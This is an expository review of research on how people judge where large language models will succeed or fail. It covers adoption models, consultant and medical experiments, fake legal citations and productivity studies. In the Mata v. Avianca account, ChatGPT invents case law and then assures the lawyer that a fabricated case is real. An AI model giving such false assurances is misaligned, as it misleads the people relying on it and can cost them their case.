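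No adoption, however, is always an equilibrium, because a firm that never uses the AI gets no results that could contradict its low opinion. This part of the theorem doesn't need projection. Dreyfuss and Raux's comparison firm doesn't project and therefore makes the best choice, but it would also have to try the AI before it could learn anything. Qi and Wang cite a similar result by De Véricourt and Gurkan, whose decision-maker learns whether a machine was right only when she follows its advice, and may hesitate for ever.

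Full adoption is an equilibrium if the AI does well enough overall. The ability model determines how much success on hard tasks can make up for failure on easy ones. In the Rasch version, with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the AI's success rates on the two kinds must add up to more than people's. Here the AI's rates add up to 132% and people's to 101%.

The firm that uses the AI for both has the strangest belief. It sees the AI get 66% of the easy tasks right, fewer than people do, yet the belief that best fits all its results is that the AI gets 90% of them right. A real manager would probably look at the easy tasks separately eventually. Dreyfuss and Raux say their model describes the "medium run", when the firm has plenty of results but hasn't yet questioned its theory.

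### Too late, then too much

Dreyfuss and Raux also model an AI that improves over time. They prove that a firm that projects fully starts using AI later than it should and then typically uses it for too many tasks. The same human success rates can illustrate this if the AI is always equally good at both kinds of task.

| AI's success rate on both kinds of task | Best use of the AI | Choices that can last under full projection |
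|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | None | None |
| 23% to 50.5% | Hard tasks | None |
| 50.5% to 78% | Hard tasks | Both, or none |
| Above 78% | Both | Both, or none |

The last column still includes "None" however good the AI becomes. The model therefore shows when full adoption could last, but not what would make a firm try it. A firm might need to see a competitor succeed or get an order from head office first.

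### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose the firm has ten tasks of each kind.

| Use of the AI | Expected successes out of 20 | Loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks only | 14.4 | 0 |
| Both | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Easy tasks only | 8.9 | 5.5 |

Overuse is less harmful than underuse here because the AI is only 12 points worse than people on the easy tasks but 43 points better on the hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux chose these rates to make full adoption as tempting as possible, so the comparison may be quite different in a real firm.

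With the same success rates, using the AI for everything does worse than never using it once easy tasks outnumber hard ones by more than about 3.6 to 1 (43 ÷ 12). With 90 easy emails and 10 hard ones, the owner of the inbox loses 10.8 good replies if she uses the AI for everything and 4.3 if she never uses it. A law firm would also be better off without the AI than using it for everything if a mistake on an easy task does more than 3.6 times as much harm as one on a hard task. For example, a filing deadline is easy to look up, but a lawyer who gets it wrong may lose the case. A firm that projects fully wouldn't notice the problem, because it believes that the AI is better at both easy and hard tasks.

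If every mistake became more harmful by the same factor, the firm's options would still rank in the same order. A person or a model attempts each of the 20 tasks whichever option the firm chooses, so every difference in the table would grow by that factor. But people seem less willing to rely on an algorithm when a decision is more serious. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which 71% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions and only 51% did so for more serious ones.

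### Sixty decisions

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their theory in August 2024 with the school mathematics questions from their earlier experiment. Each participant saw 30 easy problems and 30 hard ones in random order, with a colour showing which kind each was. For every problem, they chose either a randomly selected person or an AI to answer it, then learned whether the answer was right and earned 3 cents if it was. At the end they made one decision with more money at stake, choosing a person or the AI for ten further problems of each kind.

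All participants used ChatGPT, but it was presented in one of two ways. Half saw it as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if typed at a keyboard. The other half saw it as a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to human traits. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that people project human difficulty less onto something that seems less human, so they predicted that full adoption would be less common with the black box.

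| | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Final choice: AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |
| Final choice: AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Easy problems given to the AI, out of 30 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Hard problems given to the AI, out of 30 | 22.5 | 21.2 |

The prediction held, but the groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the difference in full adoption is between about 20 people and 9. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.016), but the gap in best choices is less certain (p = 0.046). Better choices would also improve performance only slightly in this task, since moving 18% of people from full adoption to the best choice adds about 0.2 successes per person, out of 20.

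These figures come from a second, smaller sample. The first had 150 people with Morgan and 159 with the black box, about as many as Raux (2024, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*) had preregistered. Full adoption was lower with the black box in the first sample too, which was Raux's main prediction. Raux had also predicted that the share making the best choice would rise, though less markedly, but it did not.

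Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in the first sample misjudged which problems were harder. Participants did not have to solve the problems, and many expected people to do better on the hard set than on the easy one. Someone who believes this will give the AI the wrong half of the work, even when trying to split it sensibly. When the researchers judged each choice by the person's own view of the difficulty, the black box did improve decisions. They then ran the second sample with the two sets labelled "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation for the first result is plausible, but they found it after seeing the data. The evidence that a less human presentation leads to better choices also rests on 117 people who had been told which set was harder, and office workers are not told this about their tasks.

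### Was it projection?

The theorem rules out partial adoption for anyone who projects fully, but more than half of the Morgan group chose it. Dreyfuss and Raux account for this by treating the participants as a mixture of people who project fully and people who don't. Participants' stated beliefs about success rates give a more detailed picture.

| Average belief | Morgan | Black box | True rate |
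|---|---|---|---|
| AI on easy problems, at the start | 89% | 75% | 66% |
| AI on hard problems, at the start | 79% | 63% | 66% |
| AI on easy problems, at the end | 71% | 61% | 66% |
| AI on hard problems, at the end | 70% | 65% | 66% |
| People on easy problems, at the end | 72% | 69% | 78% |
| People on hard problems, at the end | 48% | 42% | 23% |

Both groups began by expecting the AI to do better on the easy problems than on the hard ones, by 10 points in the Morgan group and 12 in the black box group. So the black box label lowered expectations overall but did not shrink this gap. By the end, the gap had almost disappeared in the Morgan group, who had learned, on average, that the AI was about equally good at both kinds of problem. But they had not learned that people were better than the AI at the easy ones, and estimated that each would get just over 70% of them right.

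That would have been hard to learn from 30 problems. If someone gives 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI will do at least as well about 30% of the time by luck. But its advantage on the hard problems is much too large to miss. Full adoption could therefore come from an ordinary lack of evidence, combined with high hopes for Morgan.

Dreyfuss and Raux have two replies to this. When they adjusted for participants' opening beliefs, the difference in full adoption stayed at about 20 points. Beliefs about the two kinds of problem were also more closely linked in the Morgan group, as one would expect if people credit a human-like AI with a single general ability. In the first sample, each extra 10 points in a participant's opening rating of Morgan on easy problems went with 4.5 extra points on hard ones, compared with 1.5 for the black box. The averages could also hide a minority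 who still projected strongly at the end, which would be enough to produce the 34%.

It is also unclear which part of the presentation mattered. Raux planned a separate analysis of participants who "suspect the black box to be an AI", which implies that the instructions didn't identify it as one. The experiment therefore compared an AI called Morgan with an unidentified machine, and the difference may be due as much to the word "AI" as to the name and logo. A third group, shown an AI with no name or logo, would have separated these effects.

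Human-like wording alone seems to have less effect. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), 954 people read descriptions of fictitious AI products in either human-like or neutral language. Overall, they were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like language, and the type of product seemed to matter more. The survey measured trust based on descriptions, though, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux studied what people conclude after watching a system succeed and fail.

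The theory also predicts underuse. On much easier problems, where people do well, a human-like presentation should lead more participants to reject the AI altogether. Raux registered this as a further test if time and money allowed, but the published experiment covers only overuse.

### Delegating, checking or doing it oneself

So far, every task has gone either to a person or to an AI whose work nobody checks. The owner of the inbox could also let a model draft her replies and read them before she sends them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much work to delegate and how much effort to put into checking it. If she catches an error, she does the task again herself. When she delegates, the chance of success is

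success = AI accuracy + (1 − AI accuracy) × share of AI errors she catches × her own accuracy

Checking takes effort, and each extra bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best plan is always to do everything herself, delegate everything and check it, or delegate everything unchecked. As her abilities or the AI's change, she can switch abruptly from one plan to another.

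A worked example with the paper's illustrative values shows the effect of a wrong belief. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and doing the task herself takes effort worth 0.5. With effort worth 0.8, she catches 44% of the AI's errors if she is good at checking and 14% if she is poor at it.

| Accuracy she believes the AI has | Good checker's plan | Real success rate | Poor checker's plan | Real success rate |
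|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (correct) | By hand | 75% | By hand | 75% |
| 67% | Delegates and checks | 77% | By hand | 75% |
| 71% | Delegates and checks | 76% | By hand | 75% |
| 72% | Delegates and checks | 76% | Delegates unchecked | 65% |
| 90% | Delegates unchecked | 65% | Delegates unchecked | 65% |

If the poor checker's estimate of how often the AI is right rises from 71% to 72%, she gives it all the work and accuracy falls by ten points. The good checker changes her plan after a smaller error in her estimate, but her checks protect the results until she believes the AI is right 90% of the time. When her estimate is 67%, she gets slightly more right than she would by hand, but the checking takes more effort than the improvement is worth to her.

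The jumps arise because all the tasks are alike, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as more tasks are delegated, the person delegating sometimes hands over only part of the work, and the change is more gradual. They also find that people who underestimate the AI do more work by hand, which reduces both the harm and the benefit the AI can bring.

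A worker can also delegate too much when her beliefs about the AI are accurate. If doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1.5 instead of 0.5, the poor checker nets 3.0 by doing it herself and 3.1 by delegating it unchecked. She therefore delegates, and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. Her employer loses more from a failure than she does, and would prefer that she do the task herself. Telling her the AI's true accuracy won't change her decision, because she already knows it.

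Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 45% of the cases entirely right alone and 39% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 37%. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference in accuracy between working alone and with help is two cases, and the calculation assumes that a clinician who can see the AI's opinion has delegated the whole reading to it. Huang and colleagues present the example as a way to calculate the model's numbers from data, not as a test of the model.

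A wrong belief changes behaviour more smoothly in Qi and Wang's model, where the worker always uses the AI and chooses only how long to spend checking its work. In a variant of the earlier example, the worker still has 100 hours and spends an hour setting up each project, but the AI gets 40% of projects right by itself.

| Share she believes the AI gets right | Checking per project | Projects | Successes |
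|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 minutes | 63 | 42 |
| 40% (correct) | 20 minutes | 75 | 43 |
| 50% | None | 100 | 40 |

She loses about three successes if she is ten points too optimistic and about one if she is ten points too pessimistic. She stops checking altogether once her belief reaches 50%, so any further optimism makes no difference. These errors do much less damage here than they did to the poor checker, because this worker starts with a good mix of work and checking and moves away from it gradually. How much a misjudgement matters therefore depends on whether the job allows such a mix or forces a choice between trusting the AI and doing without it.

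Even a worker who has accurate beliefs about an AI and a good way to check its answers may avoid it because of how using it looks to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Good feedback from a human resources evaluator could earn them a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, the workers followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse.

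## Where have such inferences failed in practice?

A bad result with an LLM doesn't by itself show that somebody generalised wrongly. A lawyer who files an invented citation may have trusted the model, or doubted it but been too busy to check. To tell which, we need to know what he had seen the model do and what he concluded from it. We have this information for a few cases in consulting, medicine, law and software development, but in most of them something other than a false inference could explain at least part of the failure.

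### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt writing. Some consultants worked on bringing a new product to market, which required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. Others had a brand-strategy case that they could solve only by combining a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes.

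*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's D3 Institute, reviews the results of a study of consultants using GPT-4, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher in quality. On the brand case, GPT-4 made their performance worse.

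| Brand-strategy case | Consultants with the right answer |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60% |

GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed something important in the interviews. According to the D3 Institute, the consultants tended to trust its analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. Most of them could have solved the case without the model.

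It is less clear that the consultants had generalised from earlier answers. Different consultants did the two kinds of work, so nobody who failed the brand case had just watched GPT-4 do well on the product task. They may have found its analysis of the case convincing. They may also have trusted it because of what they had seen it do before the experiment. The prompting overview could have lowered the score by raising their expectations or by changing what they asked, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

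Still, the experiment shows how easily a reasonable inference could go wrong. In the product work, consultants in the weaker half improved by 31% with AI and those in the stronger half by 11%. Someone whose work had just improved by almost a third would have good reason to use the model for her next assignment. If that was the brand case, she would have found nothing in the brief to suggest that the model would do badly. GPT-4 is now old, and current models may well solve this case, but their users would face the same difficulty wherever those models fail.

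### From examination scores to patients

LLMs have matched clinicians on some tests of medical question answering and diagnosis. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who uses such scores to justify offering a model to patients is making a claim about something the tests left out. The test cases already include the relevant facts, whereas a patient may begin with a message like "leg sore maybe pulled it".

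Bean and colleagues tested whether LLMs' accuracy when working alone carries over to people who use them, in an Oxford-led randomised study with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Hua and colleagues report that the LLMs alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised) adds that people with an LLM were no better than a control group at deciding what care they needed, and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

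A health service that saw the 94.9% and expected patients to get similar results would have generalised wrongly. The study's participants made no such inference, as they used an LLM because the researchers had given them one. Bean and colleagues' analysis suggests that the problem lay in the conversations, where users and models exchanged incomplete information and users had trouble making use of the models' suggestions.

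The conversation alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of users give the model the facts it needs, the model names the right condition for 95% of them, and 60% of the users given the right condition pick it out of the reply. Only about 34% of all users then end up with the right condition (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6), even though the model's medical knowledge is as good as the test showed.

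Hua and colleagues examined how models handle the start of such a conversation. Physicians wrote four scenarios in which a patient begins with a vague complaint and mentions the worrying facts later. The researchers tested each scenario on three models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one scenario, the patient reported vomiting and suspected food poisoning. No model's first reply included a question about long-term illness or medication, so their first replies didn't take into account that the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can be fatal.

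When the first message was "chest hurt", however, all three models began with a list of emergency signs and asked questions. A cautious user might test a medical chatbot with an alarming symptom like this and conclude from the careful reply that it would be just as careful about a sore leg. In the sore-leg scenario, all three suggested treatment for a strained muscle before asking anything about the risk of a blood clot. Hua and colleagues tested models, not users, so nobody knows how many people make this inference. They also chose their four scenarios to expose the problem, and ran each one only once per model and condition.

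There is better evidence that accuracy at diagnosis is a poor guide to accuracy at *triage*, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. People might expect a model that can name an illness to be right about whether the patient should go to hospital. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews studies in which average triage accuracy ranged from 58% to 70% for LLMs and from 47% to 62% for lay people. The ranges overlap, so a model that is far better than the public at naming conditions may be only slightly better at triage. But the studies used different cases and older models, and don't give a figure for current ones.

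The public does use LLMs for this decision. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health-policy organisation, in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about 13% of all adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. These users also seem inclined to believe the answers. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which people often trusted an AI's medical recommendations more than a clinician's, even when the AI was wrong. Like the consultants, though, the participants were judging advice they could see, not predicting how the AI would do on other questions.

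### Invented cases in court

*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, gives the fullest account of what a lawyer believed. Steven Schwartz represented a passenger who was suing an airline over an injury, and he used ChatGPT to look for precedents. It invented several, with courts and quotations. He later told the judge he had thought ChatGPT was a sort of super search engine, and it hadn't occurred to him that it could make cases up. When he couldn't find one of the cases elsewhere, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to find. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and its answer was yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

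Schwartz treated a chatbot like a search engine, which may return a useless case but not an invented one. The usual signs of competence were also misleading, because a person who quotes a judgment and gives its reference has usually seen it. Like the tax user who never allowed for 30% accuracy, Schwartz did not consider it possible that the chatbot had invented the case, so failing to find it could not lead him to the right explanation. His firm's research service also contributed to the mistake, because it gave him limited access to federal cases, which made checking harder.

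Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), in eDiscovery Today, gives two early totals, and the legal-technology company Vaquill gives a recent one.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
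| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The latest total includes 1,492 cases from the United States. Courts may have become better at spotting invented citations, which would raise the count even if lawyers were filing no more of them. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the rise, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a fair point, but few judges were looking for invented citations then, and nobody has much reason to go back through old filings.

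The database doesn't show that 2,184 people reasoned as Schwartz did. It includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and court decisions often record what someone filed but not what they believed. By 2026, a lawyer who files an invented case has very probably heard that chatbots invent cases. The lawyer may think newer models have stopped doing this, or may know the risk and have skipped the check to save time.

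Legal research tools look up real documents before they answer, but they still invent material. Varun Magesh and colleagues found rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Some lawyers may have concluded from *Mata* that the fault lies with general chatbots and that legal research tools are safe. A lawyer who switched to one of these tools for that reason would still have had to check every citation.

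### Does it save time?

People also decide whether to use a model partly based on how much time they expect it to save. In 2025, METR published an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had shortened it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, though this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

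The programmers misjudged tasks they had just done, so their error wasn't simply a failure to generalise. They had nothing to compare their impression with, because none of them had done the same task both with and without AI. But a mistaken impression of one task can still mislead someone about the next, since a programmer who wrongly remembers AI as having saved her an hour will expect it to save time again.

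METR then began a larger experiment with later tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for programmers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals range from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warns against quoting the 18% as a finding, because METR considers the data too compromised to be reliable.

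The problem is that programmers chose which tasks to submit to the experiment. According to a blog post by Dubach, between 30% and 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, withholds four on which AI would save 40% of the time, and submits six on which it would save 4%. The experiment would show a saving of 4%, though the average over all ten is about 18%. This assumes that she can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first experiment gives some reason to doubt that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that many programmers now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time taken for any one task a poorer measure of how much work they get done.

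METR thinks that the AI of late 2025 probably sped programmers up, by an unknown amount. If so, programmers who wrongly believed early in 2025 that AI made them faster, and never noticed their mistake, were right by the end of the year because the tools had improved.

Two experiments published in May 2026 found a similar overestimate on much smaller jobs. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, studied 1,237 people, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), by largely the same team, reports three further studies with 2,691. Both used 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, half of them easy and half slightly harder. An easy task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder version was to add seven numbers. Some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window.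 These are the averages from the larger project:

| | Expected time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With GPT-4o | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well, but their estimates of how long they would need with AI were half the actual time. On the easy tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower. In the smaller experiment, there was no difference on easy tasks, and AI saved 26 seconds on harder ones. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer, mostly because GPT-4o's long answers were hard to follow.

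A likely reason is that people picture the model's reply and forget their own work before and after it. GPT-4o took about three seconds to answer in the smaller experiment. In the larger project, people spent 49 seconds on the prompt and 38 on the response. They might also have been generalising from longer jobs, such as summarising a report, where AI had saved them time. Neither experiment recorded what participants had previously seen AI do, so this is a guess. In the smaller experiment, how often people used AI made no difference to how accurate their predictions were.

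Using AI in the session made people's beliefs about its speed on easy tasks slightly less accurate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, some participants first had to do two tasks with AI, while others did two alone. When both groups could then choose, those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were quicker to do alone. The timer was hidden, so participants couldn't see how long the tasks took with AI. Yu and colleagues point out that people may also have kept using AI out of inertia.

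Losing ten seconds is a minor failure, and people may use AI to save effort rather than time. When the researchers assigned who used AI, participants with it reported 0.6 points less mental effort on a seven-point scale. But in the study where people chose for themselves, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, so people don't seem to have been good at picking tasks where it would help.

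### Giving up on a model too soon

The opposite mistake, underestimating a model after seeing it fail, is harder to document. Court judgments record invented citations, but people who give up on a model usually leave no record of what it could have done for them.

One recent case shows how broadly people can generalise from a bad result. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, a set of exam-style cases. They reported that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies, and some of the press concluded that AI health tools were fundamentally unsafe for triage. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that this figure comes from only four cases, each in 16 versions. The test also made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and did not let it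 ask questions, which is not how patients use one.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues put the basic version of those four cases to six other models, in several formats.

| Format | Emergencies given too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Original exam format | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, one-letter answer | 21% |
| Message in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |

The free-text answers look worst, but every one counted as a failure recommended seeing a doctor the same day, whereas the scale required "emergency department now". In a separate test with an asthma case, three models picked the correct multiple-choice letter in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts. When they could answer in their own words, each recommended emergency care all 25 times. Anyone who had seen only the multiple-choice results would have greatly underestimated the advice these models give patients.

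The press therefore generalised from an exam to everyday use, just as people do when a model passes an exam. But the new results don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test it in their region, where it wasn't available. Same-day care may also come too late in a real emergency. There is no record of patients giving up the chatbot because of the coverage, or of their doing worse without it.

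Doctors may also make too little use of a good model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on diagnoses with or without an LLM. Access to the LLM did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model did well alone. The physicians may have discounted good advice, but the result doesn't show that an earlier mistake had put them off. They may instead have asked the wrong questions, as Bean and colleagues' participants did. The trial was also small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit.

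In the Dewey experiment, parents turned away from a useful chatbot after seeing its stranger mistakes. This provides the missing evidence that visible errors can lead people to decide against using a system. However, researchers chose the mistakes the parents saw. A field case would need a record of why people stopped using a model and a measure of how well it would have done had they continued, but organisations that drop a model seldom have the latter.

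### How common are these failures?

We can't calculate a failure rate from the number of court cases, because nobody has counted the filings in which people used AI. The 2,184 failures would be about 0.2% of a million such filings, or 4.4% of 50,000. Some invented citations also go unnoticed, and Charlotin includes only cases in which AI produced the false material and a court dealt with it. He says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings.

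The researchers in the consulting experiment chose the brand case because it was beyond GPT-4, so the failure rate shows what can happen on such a task but not how often consultants meet one. Even on this task, AI led about one consultant in seven to get wrong an answer they would otherwise have got right, or one in four among those who had the prompting overview. The rest noticed the problem, ignored the model or would have been wrong anyway.

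The time-saving studies come closest to measuring how often people misplace their trust, because their participants resembled the American adult population and could decide when to use AI. In the first of the three studies in the larger project, people used it for 38% of the easy tasks, though a separate group had said they would use it for only 20%. But the researchers had devised the tasks, which were short, and the loss was a few seconds. To get a comparable figure for work that matters, researchers would need a random sample of real tasks, including those people chose not to give the model, and a record of what each person expected before seeing the result.

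## What makes these inferences more reliable?

The owner of the inbox could predict her model's performance better if she learned where it fails, if the software showed her, if the model failed in simpler ways, or if somebody tested it on the emails she plans to give it. Most experiments on such measures record whether people trust an answer they can see. The human generalisation function is about questions the model hasn't answered yet, so a measure that helps people judge visible answers may not help them predict how the model will do on new questions.

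### Teaching people where a model fails

Training people to use an LLM won't necessarily teach them when not to use it. In the consulting experiment, people with GPT-4 did worse on the brand case if they had also received an overview of prompt writing.

Worked examples of a model's failures should help more than an overall error rate, especially if they come from the user's own job. Suppose a business owner assumes that if a model explains her refund policy correctly, it will also apply it correctly. An example in which the model explains the policy and then refunds the wrong client would correct that assumption, but an overall error rate wouldn't.

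But a trainer who picks memorable failures may make people too pessimistic. People bid less for Anthis and colleagues' drawing tool when they had seen it fail more often. So if a model fails one time in ten, trainees who see five failures and five successes will probably undervalue it. Strange failures, which are also easy to remember, were the ones that put parents off Dewey. Trainees should therefore also learn how often the model fails at each kind of task.

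People can learn an AI's pattern of failures through practice if the pattern is simple. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled boxes as defective or not. Marvin was right 80% of the time and failed in a fixed pattern, for example on every blue square. Players could accept its label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer, for a net gain of zero.

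Accepting a wrong label lost a player four times as much as accepting a right one earned, so the deployment threshold was 80%, exactly Marvin's accuracy. A player who accepted every label would therefore earn nothing on average, while one who knew the pattern of Marvin's errors would earn 3.2 cents per box. The true labels were random, so players couldn't judge a label by looking at the box. They had to generalise from earlier boxes, and they found this easier when the pattern involved fewer features and had no random exceptions. An LLM's failures depend on much more than colour and shape, and its users, unlike the players, seldom learn at once whether an answer was right.

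### Showing where a model is reliable

An interface could report accuracy separately for each task. Suppose that 80% of the owner's emails ask for an appointment and 20% dispute a bill, and that the model gets 98% of the first kind right and 58% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, her threshold is also 90%, so she would use the model for everything if she saw only the overall figure. Counting each right answer as a gain of 1 and each error as a loss of 9, she would gain 90 and lose 90 over 100 emails. With separate figures, she would use the model only for the appointment emails, for a net gain of 64.

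She could also make this a rule, so that the model answers any message that only asks for an appointment and she answers any that mentions an invoice. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call it *conditional delegation* when people write rules like this before an AI starts work to limit where its decisions count. They tried the idea with 240 crowdworkers on the moderation of online comments.

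Each worker wrote at least ten keyword rules. In most groups, the software reported a comment only if it contained one of the worker's keywords and the AI had classified it as toxic. Workers could search for a word and see how the AI labelled comments containing it before using it in a rule. A comparison group wrote rules that reported every comment with the keyword, without any AI, much as moderators on Reddit already do.

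Lai and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. The AI with workers' rules had higher precision than the AI alone, both on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data and on Reddit comments, where the AI was much less accurate. It also had higher precision than the rules alone on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. Explanations of the AI's decisions didn't raise precision. On Reddit, showing workers a list of the words the AI typically relied on lowered the precision of their rules taken together. The list may have drawn workers to a common swear word that Reddit users also put in harmless comments.

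Higher precision doesn't prove that the workers had learned where the AI was accurate. Suppose the AI flags 80% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, whatever words they contain. If 10% of all comments are toxic, 47% of its flags are right. If 60% of the comments containing a certain insult are toxic, 92% of its flags on those comments are right. A worker who knows which words are insulting can therefore raise precision without knowing anything about the AI.

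The rule based on the word "you" is better evidence that a rule can make use of what an AI does well. It was among the most profitable rules on Wikipedia because the AI could tell when "you" was part of a personal attack, even though the word is also very common in harmless comments. However, the experiment recorded rules rather than beliefs, and it used a classifier rather than an LLM. Vafa and colleagues suggest future work on whether interfaces like this one align LLMs more closely with people's generalisations.

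### Saying how sure the model is

A model can also word its answers to show how likely they are to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three LLMs. Each model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

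In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. To estimate the effect of matching the phrase to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In this simulation, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

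However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is uncertain is more useful to the owner of the inbox, who can look up the date of an appointment.

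The study probably overstates how badly people judge LLMs in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone with a reasonably accurate idea of how well LLMs usually perform would have overestimated their performance on these questions.

Participants judged only the answer they were shown, so the study doesn't show whether wording affects what they expect on other questions. It might, since a wrong answer that begins with "I am not sure" seems to give people less reason to distrust the next confident one. Developers should at least keep the meaning of such phrases constant. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct for a model that always overstates its confidence. But people have to relearn the correction if the link between confidence and accuracy changes.

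### A model that declines

If a model declines the questions it would probably get wrong, the user has less to predict. The owner could send it every email and answer the ones it returns. This requires the model to recognise its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of models' confidence at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In an example from the same paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its right answers.

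Taking the loss as exactly half, these are the results for 100 questions:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Model declines when unsure | 37.5 | 2 | 60.5 |

If declining a question does neither good nor harm, the cautious model is better once an error does about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The model that answers everything is more useful for brainstorming shop names, while the cautious model is better for letters about tax. It may still not be good enough for those letters, because a 5% error rate is far too high for someone who requires 99% accuracy.

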